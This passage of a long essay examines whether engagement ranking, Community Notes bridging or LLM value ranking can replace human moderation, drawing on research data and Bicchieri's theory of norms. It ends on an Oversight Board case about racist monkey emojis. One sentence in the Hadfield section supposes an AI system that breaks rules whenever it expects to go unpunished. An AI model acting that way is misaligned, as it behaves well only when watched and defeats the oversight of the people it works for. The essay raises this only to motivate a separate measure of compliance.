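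X keeps separate safety filters rather than leaving acceptability to these reactions. The May release also includes a service called Grox, whose classifiers detect spam and help enforce policy. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the filters in the August code can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it, and that they run 26 more checks on posts by strangers than on posts by accounts the user follows. One filter exists to comply with Brazilian law during the country's 2026 elections, and a comment in the code quotes the statute, which the model could not have learned about from likes and mutes.

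Engineers have had to correct the ranking by hand too. In July 2026 Nikita Bier announced that X would show people's posts more often to their "mutuals", the accounts they follow that also follow them. He said the system had been missing this information, so friends turned up less often in people's replies. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply section had ended up "feeling more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". The August code appears to include this change. For an original post by a mutual, it raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20.

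Each predicted reply adds to a post's score in X's model, and hostile arguments produce many replies. The reply section was therefore doing well by X's measure, and a person had to decide that something was wrong with it.

### What people react to and what they want

Researchers can measure whether what people engage with differs from what they approve of, and by how much. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that each user's engagement-ranked feed would have shown, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one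 on Twitter.

The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD means the average engagement-ranked tweet scored higher than about 68% of the chronological ones.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
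| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The last two rows matter most for the premise. Across all tweets, people liked what the ranking system chose slightly more than what they would have seen in date order, so engagement is some guide to taste. But it was misleading for political tweets, where the system chose angrier ones that people said they wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-ranked feed kept users on the platform longer, so the company would have considered it a success.

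The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats, and the study covered only a short period under a ranking system that X has since replaced. But more recent work supports the same conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and others. They compared each user's stated values with those expressed in the user's "Following" and "For You" feeds, and found that X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values than posts that matched them. Bernstein's explanation is that people engage with content "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it", and platforms treat both as a wish for more.

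Better AI will not fix this by itself. A stronger model would predict Dana's furious reply to post B more accurately, but the formula would still count the reply in the post's favour. A company could train a model to distinguish furious replies from friendly ones and weight them differently. It would then have to decide how much fury should count against a post, since posts about corruption and police violence also draw furious replies.

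Reddit is a useful comparison because its r/popular feed shows everyone the same posts in the same order, and users can vote posts down as well as up. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They analysed a random sample of 10,000 to learn what kept a post near the top from one recording to the next.

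Activity had by far the largest effect. Other things being equal, a post with twice as many comments had 92% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, and one with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161% higher odds. The proportion of votes that were upvotes made little difference and had no consistent direction. (A typical post on the feed had about 92% upvotes, so there was not much variation to detect.)

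Chan and colleagues also counted "undesired" comments, which a toxicity model had flagged or somebody, presumably a moderator or a bot, had removed. When the proportion of undesired comments doubled, a post's odds of staying in the top 50 rose by only 3%, but its odds of staying in the top 10 rose by 17%. The researchers don't claim that Reddit promotes such comments on purpose, although they can't rule it out. The influence also seems to run the other way, as posts at the top of the feed attracted a higher proportion of undesired comments than posts lower down. These are correlations, and Reddit may have changed its formula since 2023. Still, the ranking did not push down threads with more undesired comments, as a ranking that responded to norms should have done if removed comments are a sign that something has gone wrong in a thread.

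Another problem with treating reactions as evidence is that the feed may change the people who are reacting. In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with nearly 5,000 X users, summarised in Nature Asia (2026), turning on the "For You" feed shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. If that is right, a model trained on this year's reactions is partly learning the effects of last year's feed. The evidence is mixed, however. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party, even after three months.

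Platforms could ask users what they want to see instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten the participant most wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked ones, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets that insulted the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

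People wanted to avoid insults to themselves but were content to keep reading insults to others. That preference is understandable, but it is very different from a norm against insults. The simulation may make people look more partisan than they are, because it had only twenty tweets to choose from and offered them few civil posts by their opponents. The researchers also tried a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without narrowing the range of political views. It worked because the researchers had decided that hostility was bad and built that judgment into the ranking.

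### Agreement between people who usually disagree

If each side excuses its own behaviour when asked what is acceptable, a platform could count only the opinions that both sides share. X uses this approach, called bridging, in Community Notes, where volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to the public only when people with different viewpoints have rated it helpful. Meta has modelled its own programme on X's.

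Until February 2022 X went by a simple majority of raters. It then switched to a model that predicts every rating from four ingredients, which *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) sets out as follows:

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r is the rating the model predicts rater u will give note n, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The overall mean, μ, reflects how generous raters are in general. The rater term, iᵤ, is high for someone who finds most notes helpful. The rater factor, fᵤ, places the rater on a single axis of opinion, and the note factor, fₙ, measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that axis. The note term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

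The model estimates all the terms together from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right. The fitting process favours values that reproduce the ratings closely and penalises large ones. Two people who consistently rate the same notes the same way end up near each other on the axis, which in practice mostly tracks politics.

This example has two notes and 100 raters, 80 with a factor of +1 and 20 with a factor of −1. For simplicity, every rater term is zero.

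| | Note attacking a politician | Note correcting a date |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean (μ) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Note term (iₙ) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Note factor (fₙ) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at +1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at −1 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Average of all 100 raters | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The note attacking the politician has the higher average because most of the raters are on the side that enjoys it, so it would do very well under majority rule. In the model, most of its popularity comes from the match between its factor and the raters' factors, which leaves a note term of only 0.10. The correction has a note term of 0.30 because raters at both ends find it fairly helpful. If the publication threshold were 0.25, X would show the correction but not the attack.

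This clever design removes the easiest way to capture the system, which is to recruit more raters for one side. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares notes and ratings from the eight months before the switch with those from the seven months after, and concludes that polarisation fell. This comparison needs some caution. X put a banner in the rating screen telling contributors about the new rule, so they may have changed how they rated. Russia had also invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which probably changed the subjects of the notes.

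Requiring agreement delays notes and means fewer posts get one. In the version of the process that *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reproduces, the model uses only notes with at least five ratings, from people who have each rated at least ten notes. Until a note has enough support from both ends of the axis, it keeps the status "Needs More Ratings", and the public sees the post without it. X's feed drops most posts after about two days, so a note that takes that long to qualify will miss most of the post's readers. On subjects where the two sides disagree, a good note might never qualify. A human moderator has to decide a disputed case, whereas bridging can leave it undecided indefinitely, which favours the post because it continues to appear without the note.

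Bridging also depends on human judgement. Volunteers decide which posts need a note, look for evidence, write the text and rate one another's work. The software then counts the ratings in an unusual way, and is more like an electoral system than a moderator. A company that replaced paid fact-checkers with bridging would still rely on people's judgement but would no longer pay for it. In one respect, Community Notes preserves more of that judgement than a classifier does, because a published note, unlike the note term of 0.30, contains reasons that readers can check and dispute.

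The raters' judgements are not entirely independent. *Community Notes* (2025) explains that new contributors can rate notes but cannot write them until they have helped five notes reach the status "helpful" or "not helpful". Writers then gain or lose standing according to the status of their own notes. A contributor who wants to advance therefore has a reason to rate notes as she expects others to rate them. This may do little harm when the correct answer is easy to look up, but it is more worrying when X is trying to measure the raters' honest opinions.

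Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful, which doesn't show whether the post is acceptable, because a well-sourced note can be helpful under a post that breaks no norm. To use bridging to decide what is acceptable, a platform could ask the same raters whether a post is acceptable and fit the same model to their answers. This would assume that a post is acceptable if groups who usually disagree both accept it.

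There is a fairly good argument that this method suits norms better than facts. A claim about a vaccine can be true even if half the raters reject it. *Community Notes* cites research suggesting that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some domains, but researchers have to check accuracy separately. A norm, however, depends on people sharing it, so a supposed norm that half a group rejects is at best a weak norm for that group. If left-wing and right-wing raters agree that nobody should mock a private person for crying, their agreement is quite direct evidence that such a norm exists.

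The assumption fails when the model misses the division that matters. Suppose 100 people, 50 on the left and 50 on the right, rate a joke about Roma people. On each side, the 47 people who are not Roma find the joke acceptable and the three who are Roma do not. Because 94% of each side find it acceptable, the joke gets a high note term. The model treats the six objections as noise, although they come from the only people in the sample whom the joke is about.

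A model with a second factor might pick up this division. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses a single factor "to avoid overfitting", or fitting accidental patterns in the ratings, and expects to add more as its data grow. More factors would help only if the model had enough ratings from Roma contributors to learn from. Someone would also have to decide whose disagreement should be able to block a decision, since the model can't. Raters may divide over football clubs as well as ethnicity, and few people would let supporters of a losing team block jokes about the match.

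Bridging also discards norms that hold only in particular communities. Members of a support group for bereaved parents may all agree that nobody should post cheerful advice there, though most other people see nothing wrong with it. A model that selects for agreement across groups would miss this rule because only one group holds it. Upvotes within the support group would be a better, though imperfect, sign of the rule.

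### Ranking by values

Researchers have recently tried a more direct approach. They describe a value in words, have an LLM look for it in posts, and rank the feed accordingly. The ranking signal is then the content of the post, and people influence the ranking by choosing the value.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered field experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They used an LLM to identify posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party. For ten days, they re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 consenting participants as they browsed, showing some people more of these posts and others fewer. They found that changing people's exposure altered their affective polarisation, which is roughly how much more coldly they feel towards the other party than towards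 their own.

The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is better evidence than most research on feeds because it changed what real users saw and measured how they felt afterwards. It shows that a ranking system can act on something more meaningful than a like. However, the researchers had to decide that partisan animosity was worth reducing and define it for the model. They could not have derived that decision from the participants' behaviour.

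An effect on polarisation doesn't show that a post is unacceptable either. Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that a governor has closed polling stations in districts that voted against her, and a reader shares the story with the comment that her party can no longer be trusted with elections. The comment expresses animosity towards the party and will probably make some people dislike it more, but it may also be fair. Whether the hostility it causes is a reason to exclude it depends on whether that hostility is deserved, which can't be determined by measuring people's feelings.

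Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose the values for themselves. They started from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists 19, including caring, achievement, dominance and pleasure. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. An LLM judges which values each post expresses, each user has a weight for every value, and the system combines the two into a score:

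S = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₉e₁₉

Here e is how strongly the post expresses a value, and w is how much the user wants to see that value. The weight w is negative if the user wants to see less of it. The formula has the same form as X's, with values in place of predicted reactions.

In one experiment, with 141 people, the researchers used a questionnaire to set the weight for each value. In another, with 250 people, participants set the weights themselves and watched their feeds change. Participants then saw two versions of their own X feed, one ranked by values and one by engagement, and could generally tell which was which. This was harder when they had adjusted several values at once, although beyond a certain point adjusting more values made little further difference.

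The two rankings were almost unrelated. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's τ between them was 0.06. This statistic is the proportion of pairs of posts that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the proportion in the opposite order, so it runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for an identical order. A value of 0.06 means that about 53% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. This casts doubt on the idea that whatever users want will show up in their behaviour. If it did, feeds built from people's declared values should at least somewhat resemble feeds built from their clicks.

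Clicks are not a pure record of what people want, though a defender of engagement might argue that they are more accurate than questionnaires, in which some people no doubt flatter themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research on users who deliberately like other things so that posts they dislike will show up less. They also mention people who want to see the misinformation their relatives are reading because they hope to talk with them about it. Someone like that would click on a false story about a vaccine and ask for more like it, while disapproving of every one.

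Explicit controls let people state their preferences directly, and they are starting to reach the public. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, present MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see and change how it ranks posts. These controls solve a real problem, but it is a problem of taste rather than of what is acceptable. A user who gives a high weight to dominance might get more posts like post B, as he asked, but his consent to reading them does not help the schoolteacher. For the weights to serve as rules, a platform or a government would have to set them for everyone, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues name as a danger of their own method.

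People can also express an admirable value for bad reasons. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and the LLM rates posts for caring from 0 to 5. A nurse's thank-you to her colleagues might get a 3. A fraudster's appeal for money to treat a dying child who doesn't exist might get a 5, because the fraudster wrote it to be as moving as possible. Both ratings correctly measure the caring expressed in the posts. A separate classifier might detect the fraud from the account's history or the payment details, but the value score would have put the appeal at the top of the feed.

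The gap between values and acceptability appears in the theory behind the experiments. Schwartz holds that values apply across situations, so honesty matters whether a person is dealing with friends, colleagues or strangers. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that norms, unlike values, tend to depend on context. Someone can value honesty above almost everything and still think it wrong to reply to a widower's tribute to his wife by pointing out that she drank.

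## What a social norm is and what a system must know to apply one

In a forum for an online game, Leon admits that his team lost because he forgot to heal them. A teammate replies, "You had one job, you idiot," and Leon posts a laughing face. In a group for widows and widowers, Martin writes that he slept through the hospital's call on the night his wife died, and a stranger posts the same reply.

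Almost anyone can see that the reply to Martin is unacceptable and the reply to Leon is probably fine, but it is harder to say what they need to know to see this. The claim that ranking can replace moderation assumes that software can apply norms to new cases at least as well as people do. Testing that assumption requires a more exact account of what a norm is.

### Bicchieri's definition

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people know, expect and prefer. Her definition covers situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone can gain from cooperation. An online group fits this description because any member may sometimes want to vent at another, but all members do better if they can post without fear of attack.

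A rule R is a social norm in a population P, for situations of type S, if enough members of P meet two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to follow R in those situations, provided that (a) they believe enough other members follow it, and (b) they believe enough other members expect them to follow it. Some people also need to believe that the others want them to follow R and may reward or punish them.

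Bicchieri calls the belief in (a), which is about what people do, an empirical expectation. She calls the belief in (b), which is about what people think one another ought to do, a normative expectation.

Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist while few people follow it. Suppose the bereavement group has 200 members, and 180 of them would refrain from blaming one another as long as the others did too. If 170 of the 180 believe that the others are refraining and expect the same of them, the norm exists and the group follows it. Then a few strangers post so many insults that only 60 of the 180 still believe that most people refrain. The norm still exists by Bicchieri's definition, but most of the group may stop following it. A model that inferred the norm from recent posts would classify insults as acceptable when members most wanted a moderator to step in.

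Bicchieri uses a simple game to show how much a person's choice depends on what she expects others to do. Two members each choose to show restraint or lash out. A narrowly selfish member would lash out whatever the other did. A member who follows the norm likes it best when both show restraint, then when both lash out, then when she alone lashes out, and least when she alone shows restraint. If these outcomes have illustrative values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and p is the probability that the other person shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to her and lashing out is worth 2p + 3(1 − p). She therefore shows restraint only if p is above one half.

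A ranking system could push her below that threshold. Perhaps only 5% of replies in the group are insults, but they draw the most responses, so the system ranks them high enough that they make up 60% of what she reads. She concludes that most members insult people and starts doing it herself. The ranking has weakened the norm without changing anyone's opinion of insults.

### What people do and what they approve of

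Prohibitions are hard to detect in behaviour because obeying one leaves no record. The bereavement group's logs contain no jokes about funeral costs and no lasagne recipes, but members would be appalled by such a joke and only puzzled by a recipe.

*The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of Bicchieri's book, gives an example from Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving community of hunter-gatherers. The Ik repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and put them in debt. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. A norm of returning favours explained much of what they did, even though an observer would have seen few favours.

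People can also misjudge what others approve of. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

The gaming forum could have the same problem. Suppose 70 of its 100 regulars privately dislike the insults, but each of them thinks everyone else enjoys them. They trade insults and post laughing faces because they believe the others expect it. Taking insults in good humour is then a real norm by Bicchieri's definition, though most of the people who uphold it would like it to end. Judging by behaviour logs, the regulars would seem to enjoy the insults, but a private survey would show that most dislike them. Publishing the results might be enough to end the norm.

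### Habits, laws, platform rules and tastes

Habits can look like norms. Bicchieri points out that people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter but would go on wearing them if everyone else stopped. A harder case is the bereavement group's practice of starting each post with the name of the person who died. Some members find this comforting and would do it even if others stopped, while others do it because they think it would seem cold not to. The practice is a norm if enough members do it on condition that others do it and expect it of them.

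Laws carry formal penalties, whereas groups enforce norms informally, through anything from gossip to ostracism. An act can comply with one and violate the other. Suppose members of the gaming forum share copies of old games that shops no longer sell, and expect anyone who downloads a game to upload one in return. A member who uploads dozens more than meets the forum's norm but may break copyright law with each upload. A platform may have to remove the files, but doing so would not uphold the forum's norms.

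Members may take years to adopt a platform rule as their own, even if the company wrote it in an afternoon. Suppose a platform requires a warning on posts that give away a game's ending. At first, people comply because moderators delete posts without a warning. Later, they start scolding each other for forgetting it. The rule has probably become a norm by then, but the company can't be sure unless it drops the rule and sees whether the scolding continues.

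Even a common dislike may be only a matter of taste. Most members of the bereavement group might wince at "she's with God now" and still think anyone is entitled to write it. They don't expect one another to refrain, so there is no norm against it.

Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from moral rules, which people think they should follow whatever others do. If strangers took over the bereavement group and made taunting normal there, the social norm against it might disappear, but taunting a widower would still be wrong. A platform that enforced only each group's current norms would have no reason to intervene.

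### Settings, roles and purposes

Bicchieri's definition refers to "situations of type S", so applying it requires a way to tell which situations are of the same type. *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2007) offers a theory, called contextual integrity, for norms about personal information. People act within social contexts, such as health care or education, each of which has its own roles, norms and purposes. A norm about information specifies the type of information, who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or consent.

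A change in any of these can make an acceptable disclosure unacceptable. Nissenbaum notes that asking whether someone is married is appropriate on a date but not in an interview for a bank manager's job. Martin told fellow members about his own failing, on the understanding that it would stay in the group. If one of them copied his post into the gaming forum, the same information would have a different sender, a different audience and different terms.

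Roles don't transfer automatically from one context to another. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) describes simulated conversations on platforms such as a hobbyist forum, in which one participant asks another for personal information. In some of them, the person asking has a role that matters only in a different context. For example, Martin's doctor may ask about his medication during an appointment, but not during an online game.

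The theory is about information, but its structure also works fairly well for insults. The type of act replaces the type of information, and the other questions are who does it, to whom, in what roles and on what terms. Leon and his teammate have an understanding that they can tease each other, while Martin has none with the stranger.

Nissenbaum also treats purposes as central. She imagines a visitor from outer space who describes a hospital's roles and typical behaviour but not what the hospital is for. His audience back home could not properly understand his report. Purposes also explain why similar acts fall under different norms. For example, citizens vote in secret so that nobody can intimidate them, while members of parliament vote openly so that the public can hold them to account.

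A ranking system that has only behaviour logs is in much the same position as the visitor. An LLM is better off because it was trained on a great deal of text about hospitals and bereavement groups. It may still be wrong about a particular group with an unusual purpose, such as one for widowed people who want to laugh about death.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that contextual integrity can't be used to criticise practices that have become normal. If everyone posts photographs of themselves, the theory gives no reason to worry, even after new software lets strangers turn those photographs into fake pornography. Nissenbaum partly accepts this charge of conservatism. She treats a breach of established norms as a warning sign and a reason to ask whether the new practice serves the purposes of the context. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) applies the same test to the norms themselves,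 which are legitimate only to the extent that they support those purposes. If the gaming forum exists to help people learn the game, a norm that lets regulars insult beginners may be real but illegitimate.

Software built on the theory tends to leave this test out. According to *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), most attempts to automate contextual integrity use a fixed set of norms from legal codes, crowdsourcing or the researchers' own judgement.

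### How a group settles what counts as a violation

Members of a group may agree on a norm but disagree about whether a particular act breaks it. This problem is central to *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay starts from punishment, meaning any response that leaves someone worse off for a behaviour, including mockery and exclusion. Ordinary members do much of the punishing, and it keeps order only if they punish the same things. The group therefore needs a "classification institution", a shared source of verdicts about which acts are punishable.

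In a small group, this institution may just be conversation. When the gaming forum had 30 regulars, they could argue for an evening about whether a joke had gone too far. With 30,000 members, half may punish a remark that the other half enjoys. This creates what Hadfield calls a "demand for law", a demand for an identifiable body that can resolve such disagreements. To win members' support, its verdicts need to be stable, clear, general, neutral and based on impersonal reasoning.

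Hadfield and colleagues define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. An earlier paper, *Normative Modules* (2024), also includes the ability to reason about norms and help enforce them. Both definitions require more than knowing a list of norms, because norms change. For the same reason, Hadfield argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that static documents such as constitutions are not enough to align AI with human societies.

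The 2026 essay measures competence by comparing a system with an ideal one that already knows the norms. A system is ε-competent if it falls short of the ideal by no more than a small amount ε across a range of communities. Some shortfall may be unavoidable. Where punishment is the only thing that reveals a rule, each newcomer has to violate the rule at least once before learning it. A moderation system could learn in a similar way by leaving the insult to Martin online and watching how members react, but Martin would be the one harmed.

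A competent system could also break a rule whenever it expected to go unpunished. Hadfield and colleagues therefore add a separate measure, normative compliance, which counts acts that the community classifies as violations, whether or not anyone punishes them.

Their essay is mainly about AI agents that do tasks such as choosing suppliers for a retailer. Such an agent needs to predict how other people will judge its behaviour. Moderation software judges people's behaviour, which makes it part of the classification institution. If it removes a joke, members may take the removal as evidence of what the norm is.

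### Eight things a system must know

Together, these accounts suggest that a system must know eight things to apply a norm to a post. Platforms have four main kinds of data that could help: behaviour logs (such as clicks and reports), labelled examples (posts that someone has judged), written policy, and conversation history.

| What the system must know | In the example | Data that could help | What the data may miss |
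|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whose norm applies | The gaming forum's, the bereavement group's or the whole platform's | Written policy; conversation history | Which norm governs a post that someone copies from one group to the other |
| 2. What the norm forbids in that setting | Players may mock bad play; mourners may not blame one another | Labelled examples from the same group; written policy | Prohibitions that nobody has yet broken |
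| 3. What act the post performs | Teasing a teammate; blaming a widower | Conversation history | Dealings between the two people elsewhere |
| 4. What members expect, as distinct from what they do | Players trade insults that most of them dislike | Labelled examples, if members did the labelling; rebukes in conversation history | Views that members keep to themselves |
| 5. The norm's purpose and exceptions | Mourners need to speak freely; one may call himself an idiot | Written policy; conversation history | Exceptions that nobody has needed before |
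| 6. How serious a breach is and which response fits | A quiet word with a tactless mourner; a ban for a stranger who taunts one | Labelled examples that record the response; logs of who left afterwards | How to weigh one person's distress against another's freedom to speak |
| 7. Whether the norm is changing | Players have started to object to insults aimed at beginners | Dated behaviour logs and conversation history | Whether the change will last |
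| 8. Who may settle a dispute | The members, their moderators, the group's founder or the company | Each kind of data shows who has decided before | Who is entitled to decide now |

Labelled examples are most useful when they come from the community whose norms the system must apply. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) treated upvotes as a sign of a community's approval and found that models needed training data from that community to recognise what it valued.

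Clicks don't supply the data that the fourth item requires, but platforms could collect it by surveying members about what they do, what they think other members do, and what they think other members believe they should do. The answers would reveal a norm like the gaming forum's, which survives only because its members misjudge one another.

Enforcement makes the seventh item harder to learn. Suppose members of the gaming forum saw and reacted to 500 insults last year. This year, a model removes 480 of 500 before anyone reads them. If members have become more relaxed about insults, the platform has lost most of the evidence that would show it. If the platform then trains a new model on this year's removals, the new model will learn from the old model's decisions.

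No data of these kinds can settle the eighth item, who ought to decide. Suppose the bereavement group met by email for ten years before joining the platform, and its founder says that she should decide what mourners may say to one another. The company can't answer her by quoting its terms, even if they give it the final say, because she disputes that they give it authority over this question. Past verdicts show who decided before, and the conversation history may show that most members support her. Concluding from these who ought to decide requires a principle, such as majority rule or the rights of the site's owner, and people can dispute that too.

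One could reply, on Hadfield's account, that a group's classification institution is whichever body members rely on when they punish. Which body that is is a question of fact, and data could answer it for a group whose members rely on the same one, but while half the members follow the founder and half follow the company, no single body fills that role.

### Does predicting the verdict amount to knowing the norm?

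Someone who favours automation could argue that a model may not need separate knowledge of purposes, expectations and exceptions if it can reliably predict how each group would judge a reply.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives this view its best support, although its subject is human behaviour. It proposes that people follow norms much as an LLM produces text, by completing a pattern. They ask, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this. Some norms, such as laws, are explicit, but people follow implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, without being able to put them into words. They also enforce norms consistently while struggling to explain their judgements. If human moderators work this way, it seems unfair to demand more of software.

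Bicchieri agrees that people often follow norms automatically, by matching a situation to others they remember. But she thinks beliefs and preferences underlie this behaviour and become apparent when something challenges them. A man who always tells the truth without thinking about it may realise that he would stop if everyone else lied. A model that had learned only that he tells the truth would not predict this change.

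The strength of the case for prediction depends on which verdicts the model can predict. Suppose a test contains 1,000 replies, 980 of which resemble the training examples. A model that gets all 980 right and guesses on the other 20 would score about 99%. But only the 20 unfamiliar replies test whether it has learned the norm or just things that usually go with it.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, found that language models confuse the two. In its experiments, a small model, the newcomer, discussed difficult exam questions with two other models, the residents. The residents followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and replied "No response" whenever the newcomer broke it. Learning the rule gave the newcomer access to their reasoning, which improved its answers. With only a record of its last ten discussions,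 the newcomer mostly failed to learn the rule, even in a version that used Claude Sonnet. It did much better with an added component that inferred the rule or edited its messages to match the residents'.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual residents habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and the better they followed the real rule, the more habits they copied. In one case, the component concluded that every message must include two symbols and the words "side" and "velmish", when the rule required only one of the symbols. Next, they limited answers to 200 words and gave the residents wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but with the strongest model running the component, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

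This was a harsh test. The rules were meaningless so that the models could not rely on anything they had read, whereas an LLM already knows a lot about insults and grief. The newcomers also had to follow a rule themselves, which is different from judging other people's posts. But a moderation system could easily make the same mistake. If the gaming forum's worst bully always writes in capitals, a model trained on past removals might learn to remove posts written in capitals. It would seem to work until another bully wrote in lower case.

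A model that perfectly predicted a group's verdicts would avoid this error, but it would also predict the group's mistakes. Suppose Leon leaves in the middle of a match and the forum mocks him for it. Members later learn that his daughter was having a seizure, and they apologise. Their norm allowed mocking bad play but not bad luck, so they had misapplied it. Hadfield and colleagues draw on Adam Smith's distinction between avoiding blame and avoiding conduct that deserves blame. A model of the forum's reactions would predict that Leon would be blamed, but not whether he deserved it.

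The model could instead predict what members would say if they knew the facts and had time to reflect. That is a much better target, but a platform's records contain few such judgments for the model to learn from. Someone would also have to decide which facts members needed to know.

The *lab overview* of the MINT Research Lab at Johns Hopkins University proposes judging models mainly by their reasoning, because reasonable people disagree about verdicts. The lab asks whether a model identifies what matters, connects its reasons to features of the case, uses those reasons to reach a verdict and makes judgements that fit together. These are good questions for hard cases, but a platform still has to decide what to do with the post, and a well-argued decision to leave the insult up would not help Martin.

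When a group has made up its mind, as with the insult to Martin, a moderation system may only need to predict the group's verdict. But suppose some members of the bereavement group start making dark jokes about their own dead, and a recent widow says she can't bear to read them. Half the members agree with her, and half say the jokes help them cope. A model could correctly predict that any given member has a 50% chance of objecting, but the group has not yet reached a verdict for it to predict.

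For gaps like this, Hadfield and colleagues propose Model Specification Institutions, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would set standards for AI agents. An agent with an unclear case could refer it to a human jury or use a prediction of the jury's decision. The jury would still hear actual cases regularly, so that the predictions kept up with people's views.

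## Posts whose harm depends on who speaks, to whom and when

*Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) is a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them. It concerns two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Meta had left both posts up, but in February 2026 the Board found that they broke the company's rule against comparing people to animals. The case is a good test of the third premise, that the system has the context it needs, because the harm in these posts depends almost entirely on what the emoji refers to.

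### Two posts with a monkey emoji

A Facebook user in Brazil posted a short clip from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user had labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys making their names in Brazilian football, and captioned the post with a monkey emoji. To understand the post, a reader has to know that these Spanish clubs compete to sign young Brazilians, that many of the players are Black, and that rival fans have compared some of them to monkeys. Vinícius Júnior of Real Madrid has faced so much racist abuse that the state of Rio de Janeiro named a 2023 law against racism at sporting events after him. Someone who knew none of this might take the clip for a joke about transfer fees.

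The other post was a comment on Instagram, under a video in which a user in Ireland described seeing teenagers shout a racist slur at a Black woman in the street. The commenter hoped the situation would "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street, using monkey emojis to refer to Black people. The comment is puzzling on its own, but a reader who knows what the video is about can see that it expresses a wish to harass Black people, even without knowing much about Ireland.

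Meta's automated systems and human reviewers both failed to remove the posts. Its classifiers flagged both as possible violations, but one then cleared the Brazilian post, and the other failed to recognise that the Irish comment was in English and took no action. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta did not prioritise the reports for human review. When users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up. A fault in Meta's tools had also sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Meta removed the posts in July 2025, after the Board took up the cases.

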